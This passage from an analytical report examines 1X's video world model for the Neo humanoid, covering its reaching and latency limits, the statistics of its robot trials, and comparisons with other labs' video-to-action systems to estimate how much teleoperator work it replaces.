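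An IDM can only work from what is in the picture, though. *StableIDM* (Li, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compared four IDMs on robot recordings, and the error of each more than tripled when most of the arm was out of view. 1X selected the 70 hours of Neo recordings for tabletop tasks with the hands in view, which should make the video model more likely to keep the hands visible. Keeping them visible will be harder when Neo has to reach into the back of a cupboard.

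### Why one camera causes reaching errors

A single image doesn't determine how far away an object is. A tissue box 12 centimeters wide at a distance of 60 centimeters looks as wide as a 13-centimeter box at 65 centimeters. If the model treats the larger box as the smaller one, Neo's fingers will close five centimeters short.

Depth is even harder to judge in generated video, because there is no real hand and no real contact in it. When a hand in the video appears to touch a tissue, the same image could also show a hand slightly in front of it. Movement straight toward or away from the camera is especially hard to judge, because it changes the image least. This explains the reaching errors that 1X reported.

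The Depth Anything backbone helps only partly with this, because it also estimates depth from a single image, using what it has learned about how scenes usually look. Neo has two cameras, so it could measure depth by comparing their images, but internet video almost never has a second view.

### The human work that remains

Here are the kinds of data that went into the system, with what 1X has said about where they came from:

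| Data | Hours | What it trained | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web video | Not stated | Original video model | People filming for other reasons |
| Egocentric human video | 900 | Video model | People doing tasks; datasets not named |
| Neo recordings, filtered | 70 | Video model | Not stated |
| Robot recordings, unfiltered | 400 | IDM | Not stated |

The filtered Neo recordings are 98.5% pick-and-place. 1X's chart, which counts segments, gives 98.7% (69.4% picking and 29.3% placing). If the segments are about equally long, about one hour of the recordings covers other tasks.

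1X calls these recordings "NEO-specific sensorimotor logs", which could have come from an operator in a headset, Redwood working alone, or both. Operators probably produced at least some of them. The company rules out only *related* teleoperated demonstrations, which suggests it used others. Its June 2025 model learned from both teleoperated and autonomous episodes, and the equivalent pick-and-place data for DreamGen came from teleoperation.

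It is harder to tell how much of the 400 hours of "random play" came from human operators. The term could describe a person moving Neo's arms around through a headset, or a program moving them. In 2025, 1X listed "robot self-supervised exploration or play data" separately from teleoperation, so perhaps much of the 400 hours needed no operator.

In the worst case, where operators produced every hour and the two sets don't overlap, the total is 470 hours, or just under 12 weeks of full-time work for one person. The same person would need 250 weeks, or nearly five years, to produce 10,000 hours, the bottom of 1X's range for VLAs. The world model would then have used less than a twentieth as much robot data.

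This comparison somewhat overstates how much robot data the world model saves. The 70 hours exclude data that was filtered out, and 1X has not said how much that was. Recording an hour of robot data also takes more than an hour, because someone has to put the objects back. 1X did not train a VLA and the world model to the same reliability and count the hours for each, so the saving may shrink if the world model needs more robot data to become dependable. Still, the world model used a twentieth of the hours, so it could need many more and still save a lot.

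More importantly, the IDM's data is specific to the robot's body, not to any chore, so adding ironing takes no more operator time if the video model can already depict it. But 1X gave Neo new hands in July 2026, and an IDM trained on pictures of the old ones would presumably need new recordings.

What counts as "related" is debatable. Pulling a tissue is a new task by 1X's definition, but only the pull is new. Reaching for a small object and closing the fingers on it is also the first half of picking something up, and Neo's recordings contain many examples of that. Ironing is further from the data, although it too begins with grasping a handle. The model may therefore be learning more of each "new" task from the 70 hours than their labels suggest. This would not make 1X's claim false, but it would mean that operators had supplied in advance the movements that many tasks share.

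1X also does not claim that its model needs no robot data. Jang, Ye and colleagues wrote in 2025 that producing new behaviors without any recorded robot data remained an open research question. In *Wrist-Camera Video Diffusion as Generalizable Robot Policies* (November 2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues wrote that turning predicted video into accurate movement still typically requires recordings labeled with the robot's movements.

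People also do work that isn't counted in robot hours. In 2024, according to VentureBeat's *1x releases generative world models to train robots*, 1X had a team of "Android Operators" who helped annotate and filter its data. People or software had to annotate and filter the 70 hours too. In the January experiments, annotators also judged generated videos.

1X still wants operator data. In June 2026, five months after announcing a method that needed few operators for training, it announced its World Model Lab. 1X (2026) included "dexterous remote operated robot data" in the recipe for its next models, alongside web video, egocentric video, simulation and Neo's own experience. It did not say how much of each it would use, but it planned to train on the operators' work at an earlier stage than before.

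### Seventeen seconds for five seconds of movement

In January the video model took 11 seconds to generate five seconds of video, and the IDM took another second to extract the movements. Neo therefore stood still for 12 seconds after a request and then moved for five.

Longer chores need more clips. One that takes 60 seconds of movement needs 12 of them, so if Neo does the chore clip by clip and nothing fails, the total is

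12 × 12 + 60 = 204 seconds.

Neo would spend about 70% of that time waiting. Ten minutes of movement, perhaps enough to empty a dishwasher, would take 34 minutes. If each clip works 80% of the time, and Neo can simply try again after a failure, the average time for the one-minute chore rises to 204/0.8 = 255 seconds.

1X could save time by generating each clip while Neo carries out the previous one. The one-minute chore would then take about 149 seconds. But the server would have to start each new clip from the predicted end of the last one, because Neo would still be carrying that one out, and any error in the prediction would carry over into the next clip. To avoid pauses, the system must generate five seconds of movement in no more than five seconds, about 2.4 times as fast as it did in January.

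These figures are from January, and software of this kind tends to get faster quickly. Feng and colleagues cut the delay of a similar system by 91% within about a year of work on such methods, mainly by generating the video in small pieces instead of all at once. Speed was still a common problem, and *GenHOI* (2026) reports that the size and delay of video-based policies have kept most tests to robots with a fixed base. A humanoid can't pause for 12 seconds in the middle of a step, as it can when standing at a table.

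For a customer who is out of the house, 204 seconds instead of 60 may not matter much. The difference matters more when comparing the world model with Expert Mode, where a person can respond immediately to what Neo's cameras show, and for urgent tasks, such as watching a pan of milk on the stove.

### Acting on an old picture

A bigger problem than the wait is that Neo can't adjust its plan if the scene changes. The whole plan comes from one image, which is 12 seconds old when the hand starts to move and 17 seconds old when it stops. Engineers call this *open-loop* execution. Neo's motors may correct their own positions along the way, but Neo doesn't use new images to change the plan.

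If someone moves the tissue box during those 17 seconds, Neo will reach for the place where it was. Even if the box stays put, the tissue may tear, stick and lift the box with it, or slip from Neo's fingers. If it slips, Neo will still complete the handover shown in the video, but with an empty hand. Redwood would at least get a new observation a fifth of a second later, though it would still need to be able to respond correctly.

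Feng and colleagues measured how much feedback during movement matters on a two-armed robot. They compared a system that generates a whole video clip before moving with a version that takes in new images as it goes. On familiar tasks where nothing moved, both succeeded 72% of the time. When the experimenters moved the target object during the attempt, the whole-clip system's success rate fell to 0%, while the version with feedback succeeded 40% of the time and a VLA 48%. The robot and the models were not 1X's, but the whole-clip system had the same basic design as the one 1X announced a month later, and children or a dog would often move objects in a home.

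New images also let the robot recover from mistakes. In one of Liu and colleagues' trials, a robot closed its gripper too early and knocked a block away. It took a new image, generated a new approach and picked up the block from where it had landed. Liu and colleagues note that shorter stretches of movement between images let the robot correct mistakes sooner but require it to run the video model more often. At 1X's January timings, taking a new image after every second of movement would make the one-minute chore last 60 × 12 + 60 = 780 seconds, or 13 minutes.

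1X listed repeated replanning for tasks longer than five seconds as future work, and said it would require a memory of earlier events. A new image alone is often not enough to plan from. If Neo has watered three of five plants, a picture of the windowsill may not show which three.

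## What 1X's own robot trials measured

1X published trial results along with the January announcement. A real Neo attempted eight tasks 30 times each: steaming a shirt, grabbing chips, moving a sliding door, ironing a shirt, using a watering can, scrubbing a dish, drawing a smiley and pouring cereal. For each attempt, the world model generated a single video, and Neo acted it out regardless of the video's quality.

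Neo succeeded at least occasionally at six of the tasks, but failed all 30 attempts at drawing and all 30 at pouring. 1X says these two tasks "remain challenging", which understates the result. It shows the success rates in a bar chart and gives no percentages in the text for the other six tasks. It calls the rates "stable" across different kinds of movement.

Among the six tasks with some success, 1X counts only grabbing chips as in distribution. The other five matter for the training job because Neo sometimes managed to steam, iron, scrub, move a door and use a watering can, although the recordings of its own body showed almost only picking things up and putting them down. If 1X is right that nobody had demonstrated these tasks on the robot, Neo learned what to do with an iron from videos of people.

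It is less clear what Neo had to do to succeed. 1X does not define success for any of the tasks, and each attempt had to fit into one five-second video. Nobody irons a shirt in five seconds, so "iron shirt" presumably means pushing the iron across the fabric once or twice. With the watering can, success could mean water on the soil, or just a can tilted in the right direction. (The zero for pouring cereal makes one wonder.)

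1X also showed Neo doing tasks for which it gave no success rates. Its post has clips of two-handed tasks and of Neo interacting with people, and the press release carried by AAP mentions a toilet seat and hair brushing among the new tasks. The clips show that Neo did each of these things at least once. In June 2026, when it announced its World Model Lab, 1X wrote that Neo could now "generalize to completely unseen tasks with zero-shot execution", meaning without any examples of the task, but it gave no new success rates.

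### What 30 attempts can establish

If a robot's true success rate is *p* and it makes *n* attempts, the standard error of the measured rate is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For a task that Neo gets right half the time, 30 attempts give a standard error of about 9 percentage points. 1X's error bars extend one standard error each way, so they contain the true success rate only about two times in three. Error bars for 95% confidence would be twice as long, so with a measured success rate of 50%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to about two thirds.

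The standard error formula doesn't work when no trial succeeds. It gives a standard error of 0, as if 30 failures proved that Neo can never pour cereal. A better method is to find how high the true success rate could be before 30 straight failures become very unlikely. At a true rate of 9.5%, the chance of 30 failures in a row is 0.905³⁰, or about 5%. So Neo might be able to pour cereal almost one time in ten.

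Even a very low success rate could be enough for the flywheel, and 30 attempts are too few to rule one out. If Neo's true success rate at pouring is 1%, it will still fail all 30 attempts 74% of the time. 1X would need about 300 attempts to be reasonably sure of seeing at least one success. At 17 seconds each, that is 85 minutes of robot time, plus cleanup time.

Even 30 successes in 30 trials would be consistent with a true failure rate of nearly 10%, which is far too high for a customer who wants to leave the house while Neo irons.

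Thirty attempts per task is a lot by the standards of the field. *Kimodo-Policy* (2026), a November paper on a humanoid that walks and handles objects, reports ten per task. But *Energy-Efficient Arm Reaching for a Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which reports 30 trials on a real Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid, describes that number as too small for a success rate to be informative. It instead reports how far the hand ended up from the target on every trial. 1X could have done the same to show how large Neo's reaching errors are. This matters because a one-centimeter miss needs a different fix from a ten-centimeter miss, but a success rate counts both as failures.

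In its June 2025 technical report, 1X wrote that it takes "hundreds to thousands of samples" to get statistically significant results for one version of a policy in varied homes. Because its samples were small, the January trial is better suited to finding out whether Neo can do a task at all than how dependably it does it.

### Choosing the best of eight videos

1X suspected that many failures begin with a bad video. When Neo acted out visibly wrong videos, such as the one in which it lifts the whole tissue box, it succeeded close to 0% of the time. So 1X generated several videos at once and had Neo act out only the best one. On the "pull tissue" task, Neo succeeded 30% of the time with one video and 45% of the time with the best of eight.

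This looks like a big improvement, but it may be luck. If Neo made 30 attempts in each condition, the standard error of the 15-point difference is

√(0.30 × 0.70/30 + 0.45 × 0.55/30) ≈ 0.12,

or 12 points. In fact 1X does not give the number of attempts, and it was probably not 30, since 45% of 30 is 13.5. Twenty would fit (6 successes against 9), and so would 40 (12 against 18). With 20 attempts the standard error is 15 points and with 40 it is 11. If choosing made no difference at all, a gap this large in one direction or the other would still turn up in somewhere between a sixth and a third of such experiments. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 45%, 1X would need about 160 attempts per condition.

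Still, throwing out hopeless videos should help, and it is unclear why it didn't help more. If Neo's success depended only on the video, and the eight videos were independent, a perfect chooser would raise the success rate from 30% to 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%.

Suppose instead that Neo needs a good video, which has probability *g*, and must then carry it out properly, which has probability *e*. With one video, the success rate is *g* × *e* = 30%. With eight, there will almost always be a good one to choose, so the success rate is *e* = 45%. That makes *g* two thirds. On these numbers, the world model produced a good video two times out of three, and Neo failed to carry out a good video more than half the time. The estimate is rough, because the measurements are noisy and the chooser may have made mistakes (in which case *e* is higher). But it fits the reaching errors that 1X reported, which choosing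 between videos can't fix if they aren't visible in the videos.

1X also says that the videos tend to be too optimistic. In 2025 it reported the same problem with its earlier model, which evaluated policies. Unless its training data included failures, that model moved objects into more convenient positions or misjudged how close the hand had to be for a grasp. The failures had to be real ones from robots acting autonomously, because recordings of operators failing on purpose had "obvious biases" and did not help the model identify the failures that mattered. The January model works differently, so the finding may not carry over. If it does, real failures by autonomous robots are one kind of training data that operators can't supply well.

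A person probably chose the videos in the tissue test, since 1X left automatic selection for later. That is fine for an experiment, but in a customer's home it would be a new job for a remote worker. A chore with one minute of movement takes 12 clips, so the worker would have to compare 96 videos, or eight minutes of footage, all showing the customer's rooms. An operator in a headset could probably have finished the chore by then, so choosing between videos would reduce the need for live help only if software did it.

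None of this affected the main trial, in which Neo had one video per attempt. Its success rates might have been somewhat higher with several videos per attempt and a good automatic way to choose among them.

### What human video and longer captions added

To find out which parts of the training mattered, 1X ran ablations, experiments that leave out a component to see what gets worse. It compared three versions of the model:

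- the full one;
- one without the 900 hours of egocentric video;
- one without either the egocentric video or the expanded captions.

No version combined egocentric video with short captions. The comparison can show what longer captions add without egocentric video, and what egocentric video adds to longer captions. It can't show whether egocentric video would help if the captions were short.

1X first compared the videos themselves. Human annotators accepted or rejected each one, depending on whether it was physically plausible, completed the task and showed something that Neo's body could do. There were three test sets, each with 500 pairs of a starting image and a prompt:

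| Test set | Tasks | Surroundings | Longer captions | Egocentric video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | Mostly pick-and-place, with awkward object positions | Familiar, cluttered | Better | No change or worse |
| New tasks | Whisking, pulling a tissue, picking the bigger object, using both hands | Real, simple backgrounds | Better | Better |
| Generated images | Picking only | Unfamiliar household scenes made by an image generator | Better | Better |

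These are the most precise results in the post. With 500 videos, the standard error of an acceptance rate is at most 2.2 points, about a quarter of the maximum for 30 robot attempts. The results support 1X's main idea, since video of people improved results on exactly the sets that went beyond the robot's own recordings.

1X tested new tasks only against simple backgrounds, and its tests in unfamiliar scenes involved only picking. It did not test a new task in an unfamiliar, cluttered scene, even on video, though a customer might ask for exactly that, such as whisking eggs on a crowded counter. Annotators, like the inverse dynamics model, also have trouble judging depth from a flat image, so some of the videos they accepted would have led Neo to miss.

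1X then repeated the comparison on the robot, with 30 attempts per version at each of the six tasks that had not scored zero. All three versions did about equally well at grabbing chips, which is unsurprising because the robot's own recordings already included picking things up.

Scrubbing a dish was the hardest of the six tasks for every version, and only the full model ever succeeded. 1X says the other two misinterpreted the instruction. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of successes. If all three versions were equally good, a single success would come from the full model one time in three, while three successes would all come from it only 3.5% of the time. The kind of failure is more informative here than the count. Repeatedly misinterpreting "scrub" is a different problem from dropping the brush while trying to scrub, and more video of people doing things, with fuller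 descriptions, would plausibly solve the first problem.

1X saw "a connection" between better videos and better results on the robot. If that holds up, 1X can screen new versions of the model by looking at their videos and reserve robot trials for the best ones. The connection is plausible but not very firm, because it rests on three versions and six tasks, and results on one of those tasks hardly changed.

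### What the trials left uncontrolled

1X says it ran the comparisons "in the same setting, on the same robot", but without blind evaluation or any further control for checkpoint selection.

Blinding matters because someone has to put the iron back after every attempt and decide whether the attempt counted. If they know which version is running, even an honest person may place the iron more conveniently for the one they hope will win, or judge a borderline stroke generously. Some checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, also perform better than others by chance, which could explain part of the full model's lead.

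1X had used a stricter, double-blind design for the real-robot comparisons in the 2025 report. The software picked a model at random, and the people running the robot did not know which one it was. To its credit, 1X mentioned the difference in January.

Testing one robot in one setting is good for comparing versions, but it is weak evidence of how Neo would perform across homes. If Neo could move the sliding door 90% of the time in half of all homes and 10% of the time in the other half, its true average would be 50%. Thirty attempts at one door would instead give a result near 90% or near 10%, with a small error bar. One attempt in each of thirty homes would be a much better test of a household product. Epoch AI considers this kind of generalization, to new objects and new arrangements, the key bottleneck for household robots.

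1X also did not run a VLA on the same tasks, so the operator time saved per chore is unknown. The world model would save 50 hours of demonstrations if Redwood needed that many to iron as well as the world model does with none, but the saving would hardly matter if Redwood needed only two. Other groups run such comparisons. *$\zeta_0$* (2026), another November paper on humanoids, trained five policies on the same demonstrations and tested them on the same six tasks. *Kimodo-Policy* reports a mean success rate of 45% for its method without extra pretraining, against about 31% and 35% for two existing policies on the same robot tasks.

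Epoch AI reports that Physical Intelligence, an American company that builds VLAs, succeeded about 52% of the time on a set of very difficult tasks, such as turning a key in a lock. For most of these tasks, it had collected less than nine hours of task-specific data. The robots and tasks differ from 1X's, so this figure shouldn't be compared directly with those in 1X's chart. Still, it suggests that teaching a robot one chore may take operators little time, and that the world model's main advantage would be the number of chores it could cover.

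A comparison with a human operator would have been equally useful. If an employee wearing a headset can't draw a smiley with Neo's hands either, the hands caused the 30 failures, and a better video model won't help. If the employee can do it every time, the software caused them, and customers who want Neo to draw one will need Expert Mode for a while.

Finally, 1X did not count how often a person had to step in. In 2025 it had done so. For one task with its older robot, EVE, 1X let the policy run for ten minutes, had someone reset the scene whenever the robot got stuck, and calculated

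(successes − 3 × resets + 0.3 × attempts) / attempts.

A robot with six successes in ten attempts scores 0.9 if nobody has to help, and 0.6 if somebody has to help once. One reset therefore cancels three successes, which is probably close to how a customer would weigh them. Interventions are also what a company should report to show that a robot can work without operators. For example, Epoch AI cites a 24-hour run in which a robot from Dyna Robotics folded more than 850 napkins with a 99.4% success rate and no human interventions, though folding napkins is much easier than household work.

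### From short actions to whole chores

Even with a good success rate per step, a robot is much less likely to complete a whole chore. Ten independent steps that each succeed 80% of the time will all succeed only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Epoch AI defines cleaning a kitchen as loading and starting the dishwasher, washing other items and putting them away, and wiping the cooking surfaces. The hardest task at which Neo had any success was scrubbing one dish for five seconds, which is a small part of that chore.

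The *$\zeta_0$* trials show this drop on real robots. All five policies completed between 80% and 93% of attempts at single-stage tasks. On tasks with several stages, such as clearing a table, one existing policy completed 37% and another 63%. Adding the paper's method, which predicts how the scene and the robot's body will change, raised these to 63% and 77%, and no policy did better than 77%. All five learned from demonstrations of each task, which 1X wants to do without.

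Multiplying the success rates is too pessimistic if Neo can retry a failed step. With two tries at each step, an 80% success rate becomes 96%, and all ten steps succeed 66% of the time. With three tries, all ten succeed 92% of the time. But Neo has to notice each failure and be able to undo it. It can reach for a tissue again, but it can't undo a cereal spill. The tries also have to be reasonably independent. If Neo misjudges the depth of a shelf, it may miss the same way three times. The January trials included no retries, so they don't show which of these figures is closer to the truth.

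1X's trials give real but imprecise evidence that the world model can reduce the need for operators to record training demonstrations. Neo had some success at five tasks without demonstrations of them, which operators would otherwise have had to record. The world model can replace operators' demonstrations altogether only if 1X can make Neo succeed dependably without them, and the trials showed only occasional success.

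The trials provide very little evidence about how much live help Neo needs, because 1X did not measure whole chores or test the model in customers' homes. Even a whole-chore success rate would not be enough to work out how many operators the company needs. In the earlier example, Neo has an 80% chance of completing each step of a ten-step chore, with no retries. If an Expert stepped in only for the steps that Neo got wrong, about 89% of chores would need a person at some point, but the Expert would do only two steps in ten on average, so the hands-on work would fall by 80%. 1X could truthfully say that it had significantly reduced teleoperation, even though a stranger would still look through Neo's cameras during nearly every chore.

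## What other laboratories found about replacing demonstrations with video

1X has not compared its world model with a VLA on the same tasks, but other laboratories have tested similar systems against VLAs. Their results support 1X's central claim that a robot can do some tasks that no operator has demonstrated. They also show that the robot often fails to reproduce the video, even when the video is good. In nearly all of the experiments, the robot learned its basic movements from data that operators had recorded.

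### UniPi and DreamGen

1X cites two earlier systems as origins of its method. The older is UniPi, from 2023. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that UniPi generates a video of the task, and a separate inverse dynamics model (IDM) then compares adjacent frames to work out the movements. Neo works in broadly the same way.

DreamGen, from 2025, uses generated video to train the robot rather than to guide it during a task. Jang, Ye and colleagues generated videos, labelled them with movements using an IDM, and trained a VLA on them as if an operator had recorded them. The finished robot runs only the VLA, so it doesn't have to wait for a video as Neo did in January. But someone has to generate videos and retrain the VLA before the robot can attempt a new task, whereas Neo can try one as soon as its owner asks.

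In the main experiment, the video model learned from 2,884 teleoperated recordings of a GR1 humanoid picking things up and putting them down. Jang and colleagues then generated 50 videos for each of 14 new behaviors and trained NVIDIA's GR00T N1 policy on those videos alone. The policy scored 43.2% on average, compared with 11.2% when trained on the pick-and-place recordings. In surroundings new to the robot, the average rose from 0% to 28.5%.

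Several of the behaviors resemble 1X's test tasks. Scores rose from 0% to 20% for ironing a shirt, from 50% to 95% for watering flowers, and from 40% to 55% for pouring water. The pouring result is weaker than it looks because picking up the bottle earned half a point, so a robot that always picked it up but never poured would have scored 50%. Neo's 30 failures at pouring cereal therefore don't look unique to 1X.

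No operator demonstrated any of the 14 behaviors, though people still photographed starting scenes and wrote prompts. For other tasks on the same robot, DreamGen reports collecting 100 demonstrations each. At that rate, the 14 behaviors would have needed 1,400 demonstrations, about half as many as the pick-and-place recordings the method required. The method starts to save operator time at around 29 new behaviors, and only if a 43% success rate is good enough. It suits a company that wants its robot to do hundreds of chores much better than one that wants it only to fold laundry.

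### VERA and the step from video to movement

*Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) focuses on the IDM. It introduces VERA, a system whose video model has 14 billion parameters, like 1X's. VERA's IDM learns how each joint moves each pixel and then uses this to solve for the movements, whereas an ordinary IDM learns to predict them directly from the frames.

Suppose that turning the elbow one degree moves a fingertip three pixels to the right in the image, and turning the wrist one degree moves it one pixel right and two up. If the fingertip in the video moves five pixels right and four up, the wrist must have turned two degrees and the elbow one. In general, let δ*a* be the list of joint movements and δ*p* the shift of one pixel. For every pixel, the network predicts a table of numbers *J* (a Jacobian matrix) such that δ*p* ≈ *J*δ*a*. VERA then picks the movements that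 minimize

Σ ‖*J*δ*a* − δ*p*‖² + λ‖δ*a*‖²,

where the sum runs over all pixels and the last term discourages large movements that the video barely supports.

The paper compares this design in simulation with a reconstruction of UniPi's IDM, using the same video model for both:

| Simulated task | Dimensions of movement | UniPi-style IDM | VERA's IDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 2 | 74.4% | 92.5% |
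| Stacking, assembly and coffee tasks with one arm | 7 | 0% | 94.0% |
| Turning a cube in a robot hand | 16 | 0% | 70.0% |

The ordinary, UniPi-style IDM worked for the simplest robot and failed completely for the other two. This is a mild concern for 1X, because its IDM also predicts movements directly from frames, and each of Neo's hands had 22 degrees of freedom at launch. But the UniPi-style IDM was a rival team's reconstruction, trained on much less data than the 400 hours 1X used. 1X's larger dataset may make up for its less structured design.

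The paper also compares VERA with two rivals on a real Panda arm. On simple instructions to push or pick up an object, VERA succeeded 60% of the time. π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, succeeded 30% of the time, and DreamZero, which generates video and movements together in a single network, succeeded 90% of the time. π0.5 often did not follow the instruction and went for the wrong object. VERA failed because the arm did not follow its generated videos accurately enough, although the videos consistently showed the task completed.

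That agrees with the rough estimate from 1X's tissue test, in which Neo failed more than half the time to carry out the actions shown in a good video. On harder instructions, such as pressing the button whose color matches a wrench, VERA did better than both other systems. Keeping the video model separate seems to preserve more of what it learned from the internet but make the robot's movements less accurate.

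VERA still needed demonstrations for this arm, but nobody recorded new ones in the test room. All three systems had learned from DROID, a public dataset that people recorded by teleoperating Franka arms, and VERA's video model used 39,816 of its successful recordings. An IDM can also learn from self-play, in which a robot moves without an operator or a goal. VERA used some random movement for the simulated hand, but its IDM for the real arm learned from DROID's recorded actions.

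The tasks were also short. The one that involved the most contact was turning a cube with the fingers of a real 16-joint hand, for which the team had between 60 and 217 recordings.

VERA generates 16 frames of video, carries out the movement in the first four, then takes new images and generates the next video. This replanning avoids one of the January model's main weaknesses. In the paper's tests, very short stretches of movement made the arm hesitant and very long ones let errors build up, so an intermediate length worked best. 1X will face the same choice of length when it adds replanning to Neo.

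### EVA: grading videos by the movements they imply

In a generated video, an arm may bend where it has no joint, or jump from one position to another between frames. An IDM turns these mistakes into sudden jerks or impossible commands. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Video World Models with Executable Robot Actions via Inverse Dynamics Rewards*, used this to improve the video model. Their method, EVA, works as follows:

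1. The video model generates eight videos from the same image and instruction.
2. An IDM converts each one into joint movements.
3. A program scores the movements, deducting points for abrupt changes and for speeds or accelerations beyond the robot's limits.
4. Training makes videos like those that scored above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

No person has to judge the videos, but the score measures only whether the robot could make the movement, not whether the movement would do the job. A robot that hardly moves can score well because its motion is very smooth. After long training the model began to produce nearly motionless videos with high scores, so the team stopped training before this became common.

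The real test used a two-armed AgileX robot and 250 teleoperated demonstrations. The team tried five tasks from the training data, including stacking bowls and folding a towel with both arms, and five new ones:

| System | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Video model and IDM, before EVA | 52% | 42% |
| Video model and IDM, after EVA | 64% | 60% |
| π0, a VLA | 51% | 11% |

Each task had 20 attempts, so each percentage is based on 100 attempts, and the standard error of the difference between two percentages is about 7 points. EVA's 18-point gain on new tasks is therefore unlikely to be luck, while its 12-point gain on familiar tasks is less certain. The 49-point gap between EVA and π0 on new tasks is far too large to be chance.

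Some of the new tasks closely resembled earlier ones. Folding a piece of clothing from the bottom corners is much like folding a towel that way, and putting a plush toy in a basket is much like putting another object there. Pouring water and wiping a tray differed more from the earlier tasks.

If the team recorded the same number of demonstrations for each familiar task, it made 50 per task. At that rate, five more tasks would have taken another 250, so the method saved about as many demonstrations as it used. The team's own data came from the robot, so human video did not directly replace the demonstrations. The knowledge of pouring and wiping had to come from the video model's earlier training, which included a large amount of manipulation video.

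### When the video is right and the robot still fails

*Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) points out that separating the video from the movement adds another possible source of error, the IDM. In *IRIS*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much can go wrong at that step by giving an IDM perfect images, replacing the generated ones with frames from successful demonstrations in a simulator. The IDM had learned from 30 demonstrations of each of ten long tasks.

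The robot succeeded 76.7% of the time when the objects started where they had been in those demonstrations, but only 19.5% of the time when they started somewhere else. A better video model could not have helped, because the pictures were already correct.

The remedy was the sort of data 1X calls random play. Before the IDM saw any demonstrations, Zhang and colleagues trained it on recordings of the simulated arm moving at random. For these long tasks they collected 1.2 million steps, or about 17 hours at 20 steps a second, with no operator. Success with new arrangements rose from 19.5% to 56.5%. In a second version of the test, the system generated new images from what the camera saw as the robot worked, and success rose from 38% to 73%. (The video model had seen the new arrangements in training in that version, so only the IDM was on unfamiliar ground.)

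This is good evidence for 1X's decision to train its IDM on aimless movement. It is weaker evidence that Neo can do without demonstrations, because the IRIS system still had to learn from demonstrations of each task after its random play. The arm was also simulated, so it could move randomly for 17 hours without damaging itself or its surroundings.

Long tasks cause further trouble because small errors add up. *TC-IDM* (2026) tested several ways to turn video into movement on real tasks. With AVDC, an older method, the robot drifted further off course as a task went on, for example when putting bread in a drawer, and it failed almost all the hard tasks. AnyPos, a newer method, managed some of the tasks that AVDC could not, and TC-IDM's own method did best on nearly all of them. So part of this weakness came from particular IDMs and has already shrunk.

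### Impossible videos and the sense of touch

*Robotic Video World Models*, a survey of the field by Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026), lists faults in the video itself. Objects appear, vanish or change shape, and the models often don't follow instructions, especially in long videos.

One remedy is to generate several videos and throw out the bad ones, as 1X did in its tissue test. When Wang and colleagues tried this on three simulated tasks, picking the best of four videos by EVA's score raised success from 53% to 63.3%. Training the video model with EVA raised it to 65% and needed only one video per attempt. Smoothing the jerky movements afterwards did not help (51.7%), presumably because the jerks came from videos that were wrong in other ways. By training its model with EVA, 1X could therefore get the benefit of choosing among videos without needing a person to choose or generating seven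 videos that it then discards.

Even so, a flawless-looking video did not guarantee that the robot would succeed. In another test on three simulated tasks, people rated 81.7% of EVA's videos as perfect, but the robot completed the task 68.3% of the time.

It is harder to replace demonstrations with video for tasks that depend on touch, because video doesn't show how hard a gripper is squeezing. *VeriTouch* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers five such tasks, including picking up a potato chip, picking up an egg and erasing a whiteboard. Its model generates video together with readings from touch sensors in the gripper. A second program rejects the result if the video looks wrong, the force is implausible, or the sensors register contact when the video shows none. As in DreamGen, the remaining results become training data for other policies.

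Averaged over four policies, success was 19.4% with real demonstrations alone, 22.9% after adding unchecked generated data, and 33.8% after adding checked data. Each figure comes from 600 attempts, so the first gain could be chance, but the second is too large for that. Unchecked data added little, and most of the benefit came from checking, which first required people to annotate about 900 generated videos. The policies also still learned from 25 to 50 real demonstrations of every task, so for contact-heavy chores, generated data supplemented the operators' recordings and did not replace them.

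### Faster generation, at a price

Looking at the scene again also slows VERA and EVA down. VERA refines each video in 40 steps and then uses only a quarter of it. Wang and colleagues say their system can't yet react quickly partly because generating video takes so much computation.

Researchers have tried two main ways around this, the first of which is to generate video in fewer steps. NVIDIA's Hydra-0, introduced in August (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), is trained to produce each piece of video in four steps. Together with Feng and colleagues' speed-up, this suggests that Neo's 12-second wait was temporary.

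The second way is to stop generating video while the robot works. Hou and colleagues describe a growing family of models that learn to predict video and movements together. Some, such as Fast-WAM, leave out the video after training. DreamZero, which did best on simple instructions in the VERA comparison, belongs to the same broad family but generates both.

These joint models cannot be trained on films of people alone, so they give up the advantage that matters most for 1X's operators. They also need recordings that pair video with a robot's movements, and teleoperation is one of the main ways to get them. If 1X switches to a joint design to make Neo faster and more accurate, it may need more recordings from its operators, which would fit the recipe it announced in June.

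### What took the place of the demonstrations

Human video can replace a demonstration of a particular task. Hydra-0 can take the path of an object in a video of a person, such as a cup moving across a table, and predict how a robot would have to move to produce the same path. A small additional network then outputs the commands. Nobody has to demonstrate the task on the robot, although training the small network required recordings of the real robot, which could include clumsy and failed attempts. Alzayer, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling*, built a similar system by adapting a video model with only 15 hours of real and simulated robot data. Li and colleagues call Hydra-0 a proof of concept, and a household robot would also need a way to determine where the cup should go.

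Self-play replaces a different kind of recording, one that teaches a robot how its own body moves, but it often still begins with an operator. In *PlayPolicy* (2026), people first teleoperated a robot hand, and a policy learned from those recordings how to play with an object. The hand then played by itself and collected the rest of the data. It learned to rotate and flip objects without demonstrations of those skills, but it needed the teleoperated recordings to start playing.

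Play may also be better training data than an operator's successful demonstrations. *PlayWorld* (2026) argues that recordings of successful tasks cover only a narrow range of situations, so a video model trained on them gets very few examples of slips, bumps and near misses. 1X had linked its 2025 model's over-optimism to the same lack of failures.

Data other than video can also replace some demonstrations. In *Learning to Move Before Learning to Do* (2026), a VLA first learned from movements that a robot had collected on its own, without instructions. If that works well on a humanoid, 1X could also reduce the number of demonstrations Redwood needs, and the world model would save less operator time relative to VLAs than 1X's comparison suggests.

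### Where demonstrations still win

GR00T N1 and π0 did badly on new tasks. On tasks that operators had demonstrated, their results were much closer to those of the video-based models, and sometimes far better.

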